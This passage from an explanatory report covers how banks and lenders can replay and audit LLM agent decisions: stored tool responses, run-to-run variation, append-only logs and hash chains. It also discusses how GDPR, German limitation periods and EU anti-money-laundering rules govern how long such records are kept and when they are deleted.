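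Stored responses don't help when the agent requests something it didn't request in the original run. Suppose that in 2026 an agent checked a customer against a sanctions list, looked up the customer's profile and escalated the case. In the replay, the same model starts by requesting the profile of the customer's brother, for which the file has no stored response. The bank can stop there and report where the runs diverged, or it can let the agent query a bi-temporal customer database as it stood on the original date. Querying past records works for the bank's own data, but seldom for a web search or an outside sanctions service. The bank must also use dummy versions of any tools that act on the world, or the replay might file a second suspicious-activity report.

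Runs often take different steps even when they reach the same decision, as the July 2026 tests of newer models showed. In an earlier test, Khatchadourian gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same record, which had a negative trade price, three times. The model quarantined the record every time, but only once did it also call the tool for escalating it to a human. A log that recorded only the decisions would not have shown this difference.

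An examiner might also read too much into a single rerun. If an agent makes its usual decision 90% of the time and runs are independent, a rerun will differ from the original 18% of the time. The chance that all runs give the same decision is 73% with three runs and 43% with eight, so a bank comparing two agents should run both the same number of times.

Khatchadourian's logs are also incomplete. When an agent's decisions varied between runs, the software rewrote the log and left the lists of tool outputs empty, so evidence was lost for the cases that most needed explaining. A bank can prevent this by logging each event as it happens and never letting software edit the entry afterwards.

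### Keeping and deleting

The sample record contains a year of someone's bank statements. In the EU, the GDPR lets a lender keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Applicants can ask the lender to erase their data, except data that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A lender therefore can't keep files indefinitely in case an examiner asks for them, and has to set a retention period it can justify.

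That period may be too short for the examiner. In Germany, the ordinary limitation period for claims is three years, usually counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose. A German lender that kept the file only to defend itself might delete it at the end of 2029, a year before the examiner asks for it. Some laws set both a minimum and a maximum retention period. EU anti-money-laundering rules, for example, generally require banks to keep customer records for five years after the relationship ends and then delete the personal data.

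A lender's copies of old credit-bureau reports may contain data that the bureau itself can no longer keep. In a second SCHUFA judgment in December 2023 (joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that the bureau could not keep data about people's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. The lender has a better reason to keep these copies than the bureau had to keep the data, because it needs them to show what it based a past decision on. But it should store them apart from the data it uses to score new applications.

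Keeping less data can also destroy evidence. To store less personal data, a lender might keep only the page that the LLM cited for each figure. For the applicant with the shift allowance, the lender would keep page 1 of the payslip and delete page 2, the only proof that the LLM had made a mistake.

A lender can delete records without breaking a hash chain if the chain links only the digests and the records are stored elsewhere. However, someone could guess an applicant's details and test the guesses against the digest. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the digest, then deleting the number along with the record. The remaining digest shows that a record existed at that point in the log but reveals nothing about the applicant.

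Lenders can keep scorecards and feature code indefinitely, since these normally contain no personal data. Training data are harder to keep. The ECB wants banks to document models well enough for a third party to replicate their development, which may require the records of thousands of borrowers. Replacing names with codes gives those borrowers some protection, but the data still count as personal under the GDPR if the bank can link the codes back to people. If the bank must delete one borrower's row, retraining on the remaining data may produce slightly different trees, even with the original seed.
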